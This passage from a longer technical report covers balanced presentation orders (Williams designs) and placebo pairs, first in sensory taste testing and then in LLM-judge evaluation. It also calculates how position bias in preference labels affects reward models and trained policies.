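The rule works because the steps between neighbours in the first order are all different sizes. Going from 0 to 1 is a step of 1, from 1 to 3 is a step of 2, and from 3 to 2 is a step of 3, because the count returns to 0 after 3. Adding 1 to every number leaves the steps unchanged, so across the four orders each step starts once from each item, which produces every ordered pair.

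The same method fails for an odd number of items. With five items, an order that used each step once would move 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 places, exactly twice round the circle, and end on the item it started with. The usual solution is to add a second square, the mirror image of the first. The zigzag ABECD has steps of 1, 3, 3 and 1, and its reverse, DCEBA, has steps of 4, 2, 2 and 4. Together, the ten orders built from these two rows contain every ordered pair of neighbours twice. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) gives *n* orders for an even number *n* of treatments and 2*n* for an odd number.

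### How consumer testing took up these designs

Williams intended the designs for experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same material, where one treatment may leave a residue that affects the next. Forty years later, MacFie and colleagues applied them to hall tests, in which consumers taste products at a central venue, and published tasting orders for about 50 people per design. *On Nearly Balanced Designs for Sensory Trials* (Kunert and Sailer, 2004) reports that the usual advice until then had been to randomise the order.

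With an odd number of products, balance still required the number of tasters to be a multiple of twice the number of products, which is hard to guarantee because researchers can't be sure how many people will turn up. *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research* (Hasted, Buck and Wakeling, 2001) showed that Williams squares belong to a larger family of cyclic designs, which also includes balanced sets of three squares. With five products, researchers can therefore achieve balance with 15 or 25 tasters as well as with 10, 20 or 30.

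Researchers have used the same designs for judgments of text. *edibble* (2023) describes a study in which people rated ten compositions by beginners in Japanese. Each rater read the compositions in a different order, taken from one of three Williams squares, and could take breaks.

The items on a questionnaire also need an order. Castura and Meyners (2015), in *Best practice recommendations for attribute order in Check-All-That-Apply (CATA)*, had 93 consumers taste six breads, in orders set by Williams designs, and tick the words that applied from a list of 32. The test detected differences between breads better when each person had one fixed word order, different from other people's, than when the order changed for every bread. A labelling project with a long checklist could likewise give each labeller their own fixed order.

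When there are more samples than an assessor can judge reliably in one session, BSI's *Sensory analysis methodology balanced incomplete block designs* recommends a balanced incomplete block design. Each person judges only some of the items, and every pair of items goes to the same number of people.

Exact balance may require more people than a project has. *Optimal nested cross-over designs in sensory analysis* (Périnel and Pagès, 2004) therefore uses algorithms to find nearly balanced designs for any number of people and products. In one design, 30 people each taste five of ten products, and eight of the ten products appear exactly three times in each position. Pairs of consecutive products can't all appear equally often, because the design's 120 pairs can't be divided evenly among the 90 possible ordered pairs.

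### When people drop out

A Williams design keeps its balance only if everyone finishes. Majumdar, Dean and Lewis (2008), in *Uniformly Balanced Repeated Measurements Designs in the Presence of Subject Dropout*, cite an earlier finding that a four-item square can lose much of its precision if some people skip the last item. If everybody skips it, some comparisons become impossible in a model that includes carryover, even if many people used the same four orders. Majumdar and colleagues prove that this can't happen with five or more items if people skip only the last one.

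Losing one person entirely is less serious. Kunert and Sailer simulated a Williams design with ten assessors and five products, then removed one assessor. As a severe test, they gave one product a carryover effect of 10 points on a 10-point scale. With nine assessors, this effect raised the variance of the estimated difference between two other products from 0.31 to 0.90. But the standard analysis overestimated the variance, at about 4.4, so it was more likely to miss real differences and did not produce extra false positives.

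A badly unbalanced design did worse. Each of 15 assessors tasted three of five products, and one product directly followed another four times but never preceded it. With the same carryover effect, the analysis underestimated the variance by nearly 40%, and a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 8.9%.

### Why a systematic design still needs randomisation

Kunert and Sailer worried that testers who use a carefully balanced design would stop randomising. If the statistical model is wrong about how people's scores vary, a fixed assignment of products and people can give seriously wrong estimates. Shuffling the products within each order would protect against this but destroy the balance.

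Kunert and Sailer instead randomise which product gets which letter and which assessor gets which order. Neither step changes how often one letter follows another. They prove that this randomisation makes the standard analysis valid for a broad class of balanced designs, provided there is no carryover.

They also call neighbour-balanced designs "no panacea". The designs assume that a product adds the same amount to the score of whatever comes next, which may not be true. Testers who rely on these designs may neglect breaks and other ways to reduce carryover.

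### Why rotation misses some order effects

Developers often show an LLM the same list in several orders, usually by rotating it, and average the answers. Yuan and Yuan (2026) prove in *Rotation Is Not Enough* that averaging over rotations leaves one kind of order effect unchanged.

If the items are arranged in a circle, rotating the list changes the starting point but not the direction. ABC, BCA and CAB all go round from A to B to C, while ACB, CBA and BAC go the other way. If a hypothetical judge picks A 45% of the time in each of the first three orders and 35% of the time in each of the other three, its average over all six is 40%. Rotating ABC gives 45% every time, and rotating ACB gives 35% every time, so averaging over three rotations gets no closer to 40% than using a single order.

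Yuan and Yuan call this pattern a precedence cycle. In the simplest case, A gains from coming before B, B gains from coming before C, and C gains from coming before A. ABC and its rotations meet two of these three conditions, but the reversed orders meet only one. As in rock-paper-scissors, no ranking of the items can represent the pattern, and neither can a preference for certain positions. In mathematics, this component is called curl. *K* items have (*K* − 1)(*K* − 2)/2 independent cycles, which is 3 for four items, 10 for six and 36 for ten.

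Reversing a list reverses its direction round the circle, so showing each order along with its reverse cancels a cycle. A Williams design for an even number of items already consists of such pairs. In the four-item version, CDBA is the reverse of ABDC, and DACB is the reverse of BCAD.

To measure what averaging leaves behind, let *f*(π) be the model's probabilities for the options in order π, and let μ be their average over all *K*! orders. The total order variance is

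$$V=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\lVert f(\pi)-\mu\rVert^2$$

An average over a few orders will usually miss μ by some amount. The mean squared size of that miss, divided by *V*, is the share of order variance that remains. For *K* different orders drawn at random, the share is

$$\frac{K!-K}{K(K!-1)}$$

This is slightly less than 1/*K*, or about 16.6% for six options. The invented judge's share under rotation is 100%.

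### Results on multiple-choice questions

Yuan and Yuan tested seven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. For three of these models, the table shows the share of order variance that remained after averaging over six orders of six options.

| Six orders | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Three random orders and their reverses | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.9% |
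| Rotation | 13.5% | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| Every second rotation and its reverse | 5.9% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Williams | 5.2% | 6.6% | 2.0% |

Williams orders beat rotation on all seven models. Most of the improvement seems to come from reversal, because showing every second rotation and its reverse did nearly as well. That design is also easy to write down. For four items, it is ABCD, CDAB, DCBA and BADC.

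Rotation became less effective relative to random orders as the lists grew. With ten options, rotation left 15.5% of Qwen3.8-27B's order variance, random orders left 9.7%, and Williams orders left 4.2%. Rotation did worse than random orders on six of the seven models at that length, though some of the differences were tiny.

A different zigzag may be slightly better. For six items, its first order is ACBEFD, and later orders again add 1 to each item's number. It left less variance than the standard Williams design on five of seven models with six options, and on all seven with eight and ten. The gains were small, about 0.7 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B with six options. In the standard zigzag, items two places apart are always next to each other in the original circle. Yuan and Yuan suggest that spreading these items out helps, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

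The lower variance made answers more stable. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure from a different random starting list, the chosen answer changed 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points less often with Williams orders than with rotation. Accuracy rose by only 0.69 points on average across the seven models (95% interval 0.01 to 1.36), and the gain was not significant for any single model. The small gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because estimating a model's average answer more precisely does not correct that answer when it is wrong.

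### Results on five judges

The researchers also asked five models to judge 500 sets of four responses from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the best response is known. They showed each set in all 24 possible orders, so the shares in this table are exact for these sets.

| Judge | Variance left by rotation | Variance left by Williams | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, Williams |
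|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.3% | 4.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.2% | 7.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 49.1% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 10.8% | 5.6% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.7% | 5.0% | 42.8% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Williams orders left the least variance for every judge, but most of the gain in accuracy came simply from averaging four orders. Using four rotations instead of one order added 2 to 13 percentage points, and replacing the rotations with Williams orders added at most about 1 more.

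These judges answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each answer letter directly. The gains may be larger or smaller for judges that write out their reasoning before answering.

### The tests that failed

Yuan and Yuan preregistered eight tests, fixing the criteria for success before collecting the main results. Three passed and five failed. In the most important test that passed, Williams orders reduced the remaining variance on the two newest models by 40% to 61% compared with both rotation and random reversal pairs. The criterion was a reduction of at least 20%. The other two tests that passed concerned predictions from a small calibration sample, but simple rules of thumb predicted about as well.

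| What the test required | Result |
|---|---|
| Cycles explain why rotation did worse than random reversal pairs on Qwen3.8-27B | Not significant (*p* = 0.146 after correction) |
| Williams orders improve accuracy over rotation across the seven models | *p* = 0.027, but the test required less than 0.01 |
| Measurements of precedence effects carry over to a second judging prompt | No better than a simpler measure |
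| The calibration sample predicts how much variance each design leaves | Correlation of 0.19, against 0.33 for a baseline that used only the number of options |
| Including cycles improves predictions of which design will do better | Both versions of the rule got all eight shared predictions right |

The first failed test covered only whether cycles explain rotation's disadvantage against random reversal pairs, which is much smaller than its disadvantage against Williams orders. On three models, the researchers ran all 720 orders of six options and measured the cycles exactly. The variance from cycles that remained under rotation was larger than the whole gap between rotation and Williams orders. There is therefore strong evidence that Williams orders remove more order variance, but only weak evidence that a developer can predict the benefit in advance.

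### Why an audit can miss the same effects

A developer may also use several orders to check whether a model is sensitive to order, usually by comparing its answers across rotations and treating disagreement as a sign of sensitivity. The invented judge would pass this check because it gives the same probabilities in ABC, BCA and CAB.

Yuan and Yuan show that this is a general problem. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance from a fixed point equals the spread around the set's own mean plus the squared distance from that mean to the point. Here the numbers are the model's answers in the chosen orders, and the fixed point is μ. If the starting list is random, averaging over starting lists gives

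$$V = \text{disagreement within the audit} + \text{variance left after averaging}$$

An audit that uses the same orders as the averaging misses any order effects the averaging fails to remove. On the six-option questions, rotation audits detected 86% to 95% of the order variance and Williams audits 91% to 98%. A rotation audit is still useful, but a clean result doesn't show that the average is free of order effects.

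A better check is to run the whole averaging procedure twice, from two independent random starting lists, and compare the two averages. Half of their mean squared difference estimates the variance that remains after averaging. The invented judge would fail this check about half the time, when the two starting lists went round the circle in opposite directions.

### How many calls, and when random order is enough

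With an even number of items, a Williams design needs as many calls as rotation. With an odd number, it needs twice as many.

| Items | Rotation | Williams | Every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 720 |

The doubling is unavoidable if the orders have to cancel cycles and also give each item every position equally often. Equal positions require the number of orders to be a multiple of *K*, and putting A before B in exactly half of them requires that number to be even, so when *K* is odd, at least 2*K* orders are needed.

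A developer who can make only two calls should use a random order and its reverse. This pair gave more stable verdicts than two neighbouring rotations on all five judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 49.1% to 58.4%, compared with 62.0% for four Williams orders.

The developer should assign responses to letters at random for each prompt, for much the same reason Kunert and Sailer give for products. Yuan and Yuan's results for averaging also assume a random starting list. If one call fails, the developer should rerun it or drop its mirror image too, because cycles cancel only when both orders in a pair count equally.

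Random order works well when you need only an average over many prompts or people. If 24 people each taste four products in a random order, typically between 4 and 8 of them will taste A first, compared with 6 in a balanced design. With 2,400 people, the number will typically be within about 4% of 600. Orders also come out nearly balanced when an LLM judge ranks systems over thousands of prompts. As with pairs, it is therefore usually better to use extra calls on new prompts than on repeating the same prompts in other orders.

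Balancing the order is more useful when there are few judgments per item, or when each prompt's result matters separately, such as when a developer picks the best of four responses for training. Even then, the benefit may be small. In simulations with batches of six items, Li and Ding found that Williams orders raised the chance of picking the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge with a strong first-item effect, and made no detectable difference for a judge without one.

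## What do identical pairs and a "no preference" option reveal?

Most consumers will report a preference between two identical samples, so a taste test can record many preferences even when few are real. LLM judges rarely pick a winner between two copies of the same text, but a judge that passes this test may still choose by position when two equally good answers differ in wording.

### Preferences between identical samples

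A placebo pair is two identical items that researchers present as if they might differ. In 1980 Ennis and Collins mailed pairs of cigarettes to people's homes and asked which they preferred. Cigarette A came from the start of a production run and cigarette B from the end of the same run. Yet 40% of people preferred A, 40% preferred B, and only 20% reported no preference. The split was similar for all four brands in the study, which included 1,787 people in total.

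Many later experiments involved the sensory scientists Michael O'Mahony, in California, and Kwang-Ok Kim, in Seoul. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave identical pairs to more than 2,000 people. When the samples were potato chips and the form had one "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose it, whether it was listed first, second or third. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans. When the form had two or three "no preference" options, up to 60% of people chose one of them.

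These shares are close to what random picking would produce, which is 33% for one option out of three and 60% for three out of five. That may be a coincidence, but the share clearly depends on the form, so a tester can't use a figure from a study that used a different form.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that most people also reported false preferences between identical samples of orange juice and of chocolate chip cookies. Slightly fewer did so when the researchers asked them to score how much they liked each sample and then compared the scores. A six-point scale produced the fewest false preferences, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its small number of categories. Two scores are more likely to match on a coarse scale, but such a scale could also hide a small real preference.

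### Why people report false preferences

People may state a preference between identical samples because they think the test demands a choice. Someone asked which of two samples is better can reasonably assume that they differ. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence for this explanation. In most studies, only 20% to 35% of people report no preference between identical samples. In this one, which used unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the demand, 80% to 90% did.

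The samples may also differ by chance. One potato chip may be saltier than another, for example, and someone may prefer it. Random differences between individual cigarettes would produce an even split like the one Ennis and Collins found, whereas a consistent difference between the start and end of the production run would probably have favoured one cigarette. Order can matter too, as in Mitchell's whiskey test, where the preference for the first sample was strongest when the two were identical. Contrast with an earlier pair seems less important, since Kim and colleagues saw only occasional, slight signs of it.

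A wish to please the experimenter is probably not the whole explanation. Jeon and colleagues gave Korean consumers a form with two "no preference" options, and only those who answered anonymously chose these options significantly less often than Americans. If people were just being polite, anonymity should have led them to choose "no preference" more often.

Thurstone's model can combine these explanations. *A Thurstonian model and statistical inference* applies it to real and placebo pairs together. A person reports a preference only if the difference between the two impressions is larger than a threshold, τ. For identical samples, the share of people with no preference is

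$$2\Phi(\tau/\sigma)-1$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference. A share of 30% implies a threshold of about 0.39σ. Chance provides the difference in impressions, and pressure to choose lowers the threshold.

### Using identical pairs as a baseline

In 2012 Daniel and John Ennis proposed the term "identicality norm" for the share of people expected to report a preference between identical samples in a given product category. Testers can compare the results for two different products with this norm instead of assuming that every stated preference is genuine.

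Suppose 300 people compare products A and B, and 45% choose A, 35% choose B and 20% choose "no preference". The table adds two possible placebo results, each from another 300 people. All the counts are invented.

| Pair | Prefer A | Prefer B | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pair | 135 | 105 | 60 |
| Identical pair, norm of 80% | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Identical pair, norm of 60% | 90 | 90 | 120 |

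If the norm is 80%, the real pair produced no more preferences than identical samples would. A's lead of 30 people is the only sign of a real preference, and a lead that large in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

If the norm is 60%, the same result looks very different. Suppose that a share *f* of people have a real preference and the rest respond as they would to identical samples. Since 40% of people report no preference between identical samples but only 20% do for the real pair,

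$$0.20=(1-f)\times 0.40$$

and *f* is 50%. The other half of the sample would add 15 percentage points to each product, which leaves 30% of people who really prefer A and 20% who really prefer B. With groups this small, the true value of *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 62%.

A norm can also help interpret an even split. If the real pair had split 40–40–20, a norm of 80% would suggest that nobody could tell the products apart, while a norm of 60% would suggest that a quarter of people really preferred A and another quarter B.

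The norm is itself an estimate, and treating it as exact produces too many false positives. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, showed that the original test for comparing results with a norm has this problem unless the norm comes from a very large sample. For example, if the norm comes from 300 people, a standard chi-squared test that treats it as exact would give a false positive in about 14% of studies with another 300 people, instead of the intended 5%.

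Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests and found two that work well at ordinary sample sizes. One of these can be split into parts, much like an analysis of variance. In the example, one part could test whether A beats B and another whether the real pair produces more preferences than the identical pair. The statistic for A against B is 3.75, just below the 3.84 needed for significance. The statistic for the number of preferences is 0 if the norm is 80% and 28.6 if it is 60%.

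Identical pairs also show whether people favour a position. Suppose 42% prefer the first of two identical samples, 28% prefer the second and 30% have no preference. If products A and B come first equally often in the real test, the expected share for each is 35%. Jeon and colleagues adjust for counterbalancing when they use placebo responses this way.

The same people can also judge both the placebo pair and the real pair, an approach that Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony (2007) called "Be your own placebo". The statistical test then has to allow for each person answering twice. Zhang, Halim and colleagues (2016), in *Paired Preference Tests*, also asked people how strong their preferences were. They treated answers to the placebo pair as noise and answers to the real pair as signal plus noise. This gave a separate measure of preference for each product, so people who preferred one product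 did not cancel out those who preferred the other.

### Screening out people who report false preferences

A tester could instead remove everyone who reports a preference between identical samples. In another paper called *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) point out that this greatly reduces the sample. They found with chips, milk and orange juice that asking about buying instead of liking can reduce the loss. The reversed instructions used by Xia and colleagues keep most of the sample, but they might also discourage people from reporting weak but real preferences. Testing for this would require a pair with a small, known difference.

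Screening also relies on one answer to show what kind of judge a person is. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2018), 90 consumers compared two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks using three test methods. Even people who were consistent within one method often changed their preference in another. Overall, though, the saltier chips and the sweeter drink came out ahead with every method. Lam and colleagues therefore suggest relying on combined results when the differences between products are small.

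Another version presents three samples, two of them identical, and removes anyone who prefers one of the identical samples to the other. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, tried this with 256 people and orange juices that were hard to tell apart. People tended to disfavor whichever juice differed from the other two, so the screening method introduced a presentation effect of its own.

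Testers can also repeat the real pair and remove people who choose differently the second time. An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes 119 tests in which this method revealed 13 significant differences that simpler methods would have missed. It also reports that 60% to 80% of people often can't tell the products apart. But someone who chooses at random will repeat their choice half the time, so many people with no preference stay in the sample.

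### Forced choice or a "no preference" option?

Testers disagree about whether to offer a "no preference" option. The wine-tasting protocol in the Australian Wine Research Institute's *Paired preference* requires a choice. ASTM's 2012 test method allows either format, and in the forced-choice version people with no preference are supposed to pick at random. ASTM's separate guide to advertising claims has changed its advice. According to *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (Castura, 2018), the 1998 edition recommended a forced-choice question but let the interviewer accept "no preference" as an answer. The 2016 edition recommends printing the option on the ballot.

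Few people say they have no preference if the form doesn't offer that answer. In Hunt's test of chewing gums, the form had a blank for the name of the chosen gum. Among 8,000 people, 0.0% reported no preference when asked which gum they liked better overall. The share was below 6% on every other question except which gum stuck more to their teeth, where it was 47%.

Forced choice is simple to analyse, and people who feel unsure may still lean towards the better product. The objection is that an answer from someone with no preference has no clear meaning. The threshold model suggests that offering a "no preference" option can also make a test more sensitive. Suppose A is better than B by a quarter of σ and people use the threshold of 0.39σ from above. With forced choice, 60% choose A. With a "no preference" option, 45% choose A, 26% choose B and 29% choose neither, so A gets 63% of the stated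 preferences. A study with the option would need about 18% fewer people to detect A's lead than one with forced choice.

That advantage depends on people using the option for close calls. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) supports this assumption. In its seven studies, shoppers were more likely to put off a choice when no product had a decisive advantage. If people chose "no preference" just to finish sooner, researchers would need to recruit about 40% more people to make up for losing 29% of the answers.

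In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2020) required some people to choose between real goods and let others defer the choice at a small cost. Those who could defer generally made more consistent choices. But deferring removes the hardest choices, much as discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts does for LLM judges, so the result doesn't show that the option improved anyone's judgment.

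### How to count ties

A tester who offers a "no preference" option has to decide what to do with the ties. Baumgardner and Tatham, two market researchers, compare four methods. The table applies them to the real pair from the worked example, which received 135 votes for A, 105 for B and 60 ties.

| Method | Votes for A | Votes for B | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the ties evenly | 165 | 135 | 0.083 |
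| Leave out the ties | 135 | 105 | 0.053 |
| Keep the ties as a third answer (trinomial test) | 135 | 105 | 0.053 |
| Split the ties in proportion to the other votes | 169 | 131 | 0.030 |

Only the proportional split gives a significant result at the 5% level, because it counts the 60 people with no preference as if they had voted in the same proportions as everyone else. When the products are equally popular, this method gives a false positive about 8% of the time if 20% of people have no preference, and about 21% of the time if 60% have none.

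Splitting the no-preference votes evenly keeps A's lead at 30 votes but adds 60 votes to the total, which makes the standard test too cautious. Baumgardner and Tatham also dislike "giving a consumer a response that we make up". They recommend the trinomial test, which gives almost the same result as leaving out the ties. Under ASTM's test method, testers should report the percentage of people with no preference, however they handle those votes. Without that percentage, 56% for A could be a share of nearly everyone tested or of only the few who had a preference.

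### Identical texts and LLM judges

Two copies of a text make a perfect placebo pair for an LLM judge because they don't differ even by chance. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a judge's preference between identical texts "dark current", after the small signal that light sensors produce even in complete darkness.

Their main experiment used 102 questions from RewardBench 2 and two Qwen models as judges. A neutral prompt asked for the better answer, or a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. A strict prompt allowed a winner only if one answer had a material advantage in quality. Both judges called every identical pair a tie under both prompts. With 102 pairs per condition, the true rate of false preferences could still be as high as about 3%.

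Judges did much worse on answers that were equally good but not identical. In an earlier experiment, Usami and colleagues made 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Three judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

| Judge | Same position both times | Same answer both times | Preference in one order only | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
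| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical texts. Llama 3.1 8B therefore passed the duplicate test, but it chose by position on 58 of 60 equal pairs, in which the two answers met the same requirements. Qwen 2.5 14B's 27 consistent choices are harder to interpret, because one answer may still have read better than the other.

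An identical pair is probably a much easier test for a language model than for a human taster. A taster can't see that two cups hold the same cola, but a model can recognise a repeated text without judging its quality. Two differently worded answers of equal quality are closer to what the taster faces.

Pairs of blank answers should be tested separately from pairs of identical text. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 blank pairs but in none of the 40 text pairs, so combining them would give a misleading false-preference rate of 67%.

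### What a stricter prompt costs

In the same experiment, the strict prompt reduced Qwen 2.5 32B's false preferences on the equal pairs from 26% of verdicts to zero, but it also made the judge miss more real differences. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge chose the better answer 94% of the time with the original prompt and 50% with the strict one. In most of the cases it missed, the judge declared a tie.

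A higher threshold could explain both changes. In Thurstone's model, the original results fit a real difference of about 2.7σ and a threshold of 1.1σ. Raising the threshold to 2.7σ would reduce detection to 50% and false preferences to less than 1%, or about one in the 120 verdicts. But a judge that had also become somewhat worse at telling answers apart could produce similar results. Usami and colleagues originally claimed that the strict prompt had not reduced this ability, but withdrew the claim in a later version of the paper.

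### Why a judge can pass and still be useless

A judge that always answers "tie" would pass any duplicate test but never identify a better answer. For each of the 102 questions, Usami and colleagues therefore also had the judges compare the good answer with a worse one of similar length, in both orders. They later repeated the test with other models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge and prompt | False preferences on 102 identical pairs | Correct on real pairs | Tie | Wrong |
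|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, neutral | 0 | 82% | 0% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, strict | 0 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, neutral | 0 | 87% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, strict | 0 | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 | 87% | 7% | 6% |

The neutral prompt with gpt-oss-120b was the only condition that produced any false preferences (2 out of 102), but it was also one of the most accurate. A developer who relied on the duplicate test alone would rank it below Qwen 2.5 32B with the strict prompt, which was right only 59% of the time. Two false preferences are also too few to show a real difference from zero.

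Average accuracy can also hide poor results on particular kinds of questions. In a test on 485 questions, another Qwen model had no false preferences on duplicates and chose the better answer 80% of the time with the strict prompt. But on questions that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 38% of the time.

Judges can do well on both tests when quality is easy to define. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming problems, each with one faulty program and two correct ones that used different code. They checked every allowed input to confirm that the two correct programs always gave the same results. Three recent models judged every pair of correct programs a tie, and each chose the correct program over the faulty one in more than 90% of comparisons. The programs were simple, though, and few chatbot answers can be checked this completely.

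Whether a strict prompt is worthwhile depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. Qwen 2.5 32B gave 35 wrong choices and 1 tie with the neutral prompt, and 16 wrong choices, 67 ties and 1 unusable answer with the strict prompt. If an unusable answer is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. For Qwen 3.6 35B, the strict prompt increased both ties and wrong choices, so the neutral prompt is better no matter how bad a tie is.

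## What do presentation effects do to reward models and trained policies?

The damage from a position effect depends on how the order of the responses was chosen. If the order was random, the effect mostly weakens the preferences that the reward model learns. If one source's responses usually come first, the reward model can learn to favour that source. A reward model that takes both responses as input can also learn to favour a position. No published study appears to follow a position effect from the labels to a deployed model, so estimates of the effect on policies rely mainly on calculation.

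### Random order weakens the reward

As explained earlier, if the reward model doesn't account for position, randomizing the order multiplies the estimated gap between close responses by 1 − *D*². With β at 1, a gap of 0.5 is estimated as about 0.40.

What this does to a policy depends on how training uses the scores. Developers usually want high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with, so they subtract a penalty for the distance. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

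$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π(*y*) is the policy's probability of writing response *y*, π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability, and *r*(*y*) is the reward. The logarithms, averaged over the policy's responses, give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. The strength of the penalty is λ. (Many papers call it β, which here means the position term.) The best possible policy is

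$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of response A against response B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\lambda}$. Shrinking every reward gap to a fraction *c* of its true size has the same effect as raising the penalty from λ to λ/*c*.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, A is better by 0.5, and λ is 0.25. The trained policy should choose A over B 88% of the time. If the gap is measured as 0.40 instead, the policy chooses A 83% of the time, and lowering λ to 0.20 restores the 88%. Shrinking all gaps uniformly keeps the policy closer to the starting model, but doesn't make training favour the wrong response.

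Some training algorithms automatically cancel a uniform shrinking of rewards. One is GRPO, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change the result.

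Neither a lower λ nor GRPO restores the lost information, and both magnify the reward model's errors along with its preferences. On close pairs, a developer needs about 1.3 times as many labels from a judge with a β of 1 as from an unbiased judge if the developer records and models the order, and 1.6 times as many otherwise. With a β of 0.1, the developer needs at most about half a percent more labels, so randomizing the order is nearly a complete solution for a bias that small.

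### Why uneven shrinkage does more harm

A single λ can't correct shrinkage that varies between prompts. Suppose a judge has a *D* of 0.2 on coding prompts and 0.8 on essays, and the better response leads by 0.5 on both. The fitted gaps are about 0.48 and 0.18. With λ at 0.25, the policy chooses the better code 87% of the time but the better essay only 67%. Lowering λ to 0.09 corrects the shrinkage on essays, but the policy then chooses the better code 99.5% of the time, so it moves much further from the starting model on code than the developer intended.

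Shrinkage that varies between judges can change which response wins. Suppose one judge assesses safety, another assesses helpfulness, and the developer adds their rewards. Response A leads by 1 on safety and response B leads by 0.8 on helpfulness, so A should win by 0.2. If the safety judge has a *D* of 0.6 and the helpfulness judge has no position effect, A's lead on safety shrinks to about 0.66 and B wins by 0.14. With λ at 0.25, the policy's chance of choosing A over B falls from 69% to 37%, and lowering λ strengthens the preference for B.

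The safety judge was more sensitive to order than the helpfulness judge, so helpfulness ended up with more weight than safety, though the developer never decided that it should. Randomizing the order doesn't prevent this, but including a position term for each judge can largely correct it.

### When position becomes a reward for a source

Suppose a developer collects comparisons between an old model and an equally good new one, and always shows the new model's response second. Labellers favour the second response by 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is about the size of the lean in HelpSteer2-Preference if position explains most of it. The new model then wins 52.5% of comparisons, and a reward model without a position term fits those extra wins as a quality advantage of 0.1.

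An ordinary reward model receives only the text, so it can reward the new model's responses only if some feature of the text distinguishes them, such as length, formatting or a frequently used phrase. The feature needn't distinguish them perfectly. If 80% of the new model's responses contain bullet points and 20% of the old model's do, a reward model that relies on bullet points alone would give them a false reward of about 0.09.

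Training can turn this small reward into a large change in behaviour. The table assumes that the reward model detects the new model's style perfectly and that the starting model uses both styles equally often.

| Penalty λ | Policy uses the new model's style |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 88% |

Xu and colleagues set the equivalent of λ to 0.1 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula gives the ideal endpoint of training, and real training usually stops earlier, so the actual shift would probably be smaller. But the shift would be in the wrong direction whenever the old model's responses were slightly better. If they were better by 0.05, the labels would make the new model's responses look better by 0.05.

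With about 3,100 comparisons, the developer would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant advantage for the new model even if the two models were equally good. The false reward is smaller if the order is only partly unbalanced. If the new model comes second in 60% of comparisons, it gets the favoured position 20 percentage points more often than the other model (60% minus 40%), and the false reward falls to about 0.02. Random order reduces it to zero on average.

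LLM judges can produce much larger false rewards. GPT-4o-mini's estimated position term on news summaries was −1.14, so a source always shown second would get an advantage more than ten times as large as in this example.

### False groups of tasters

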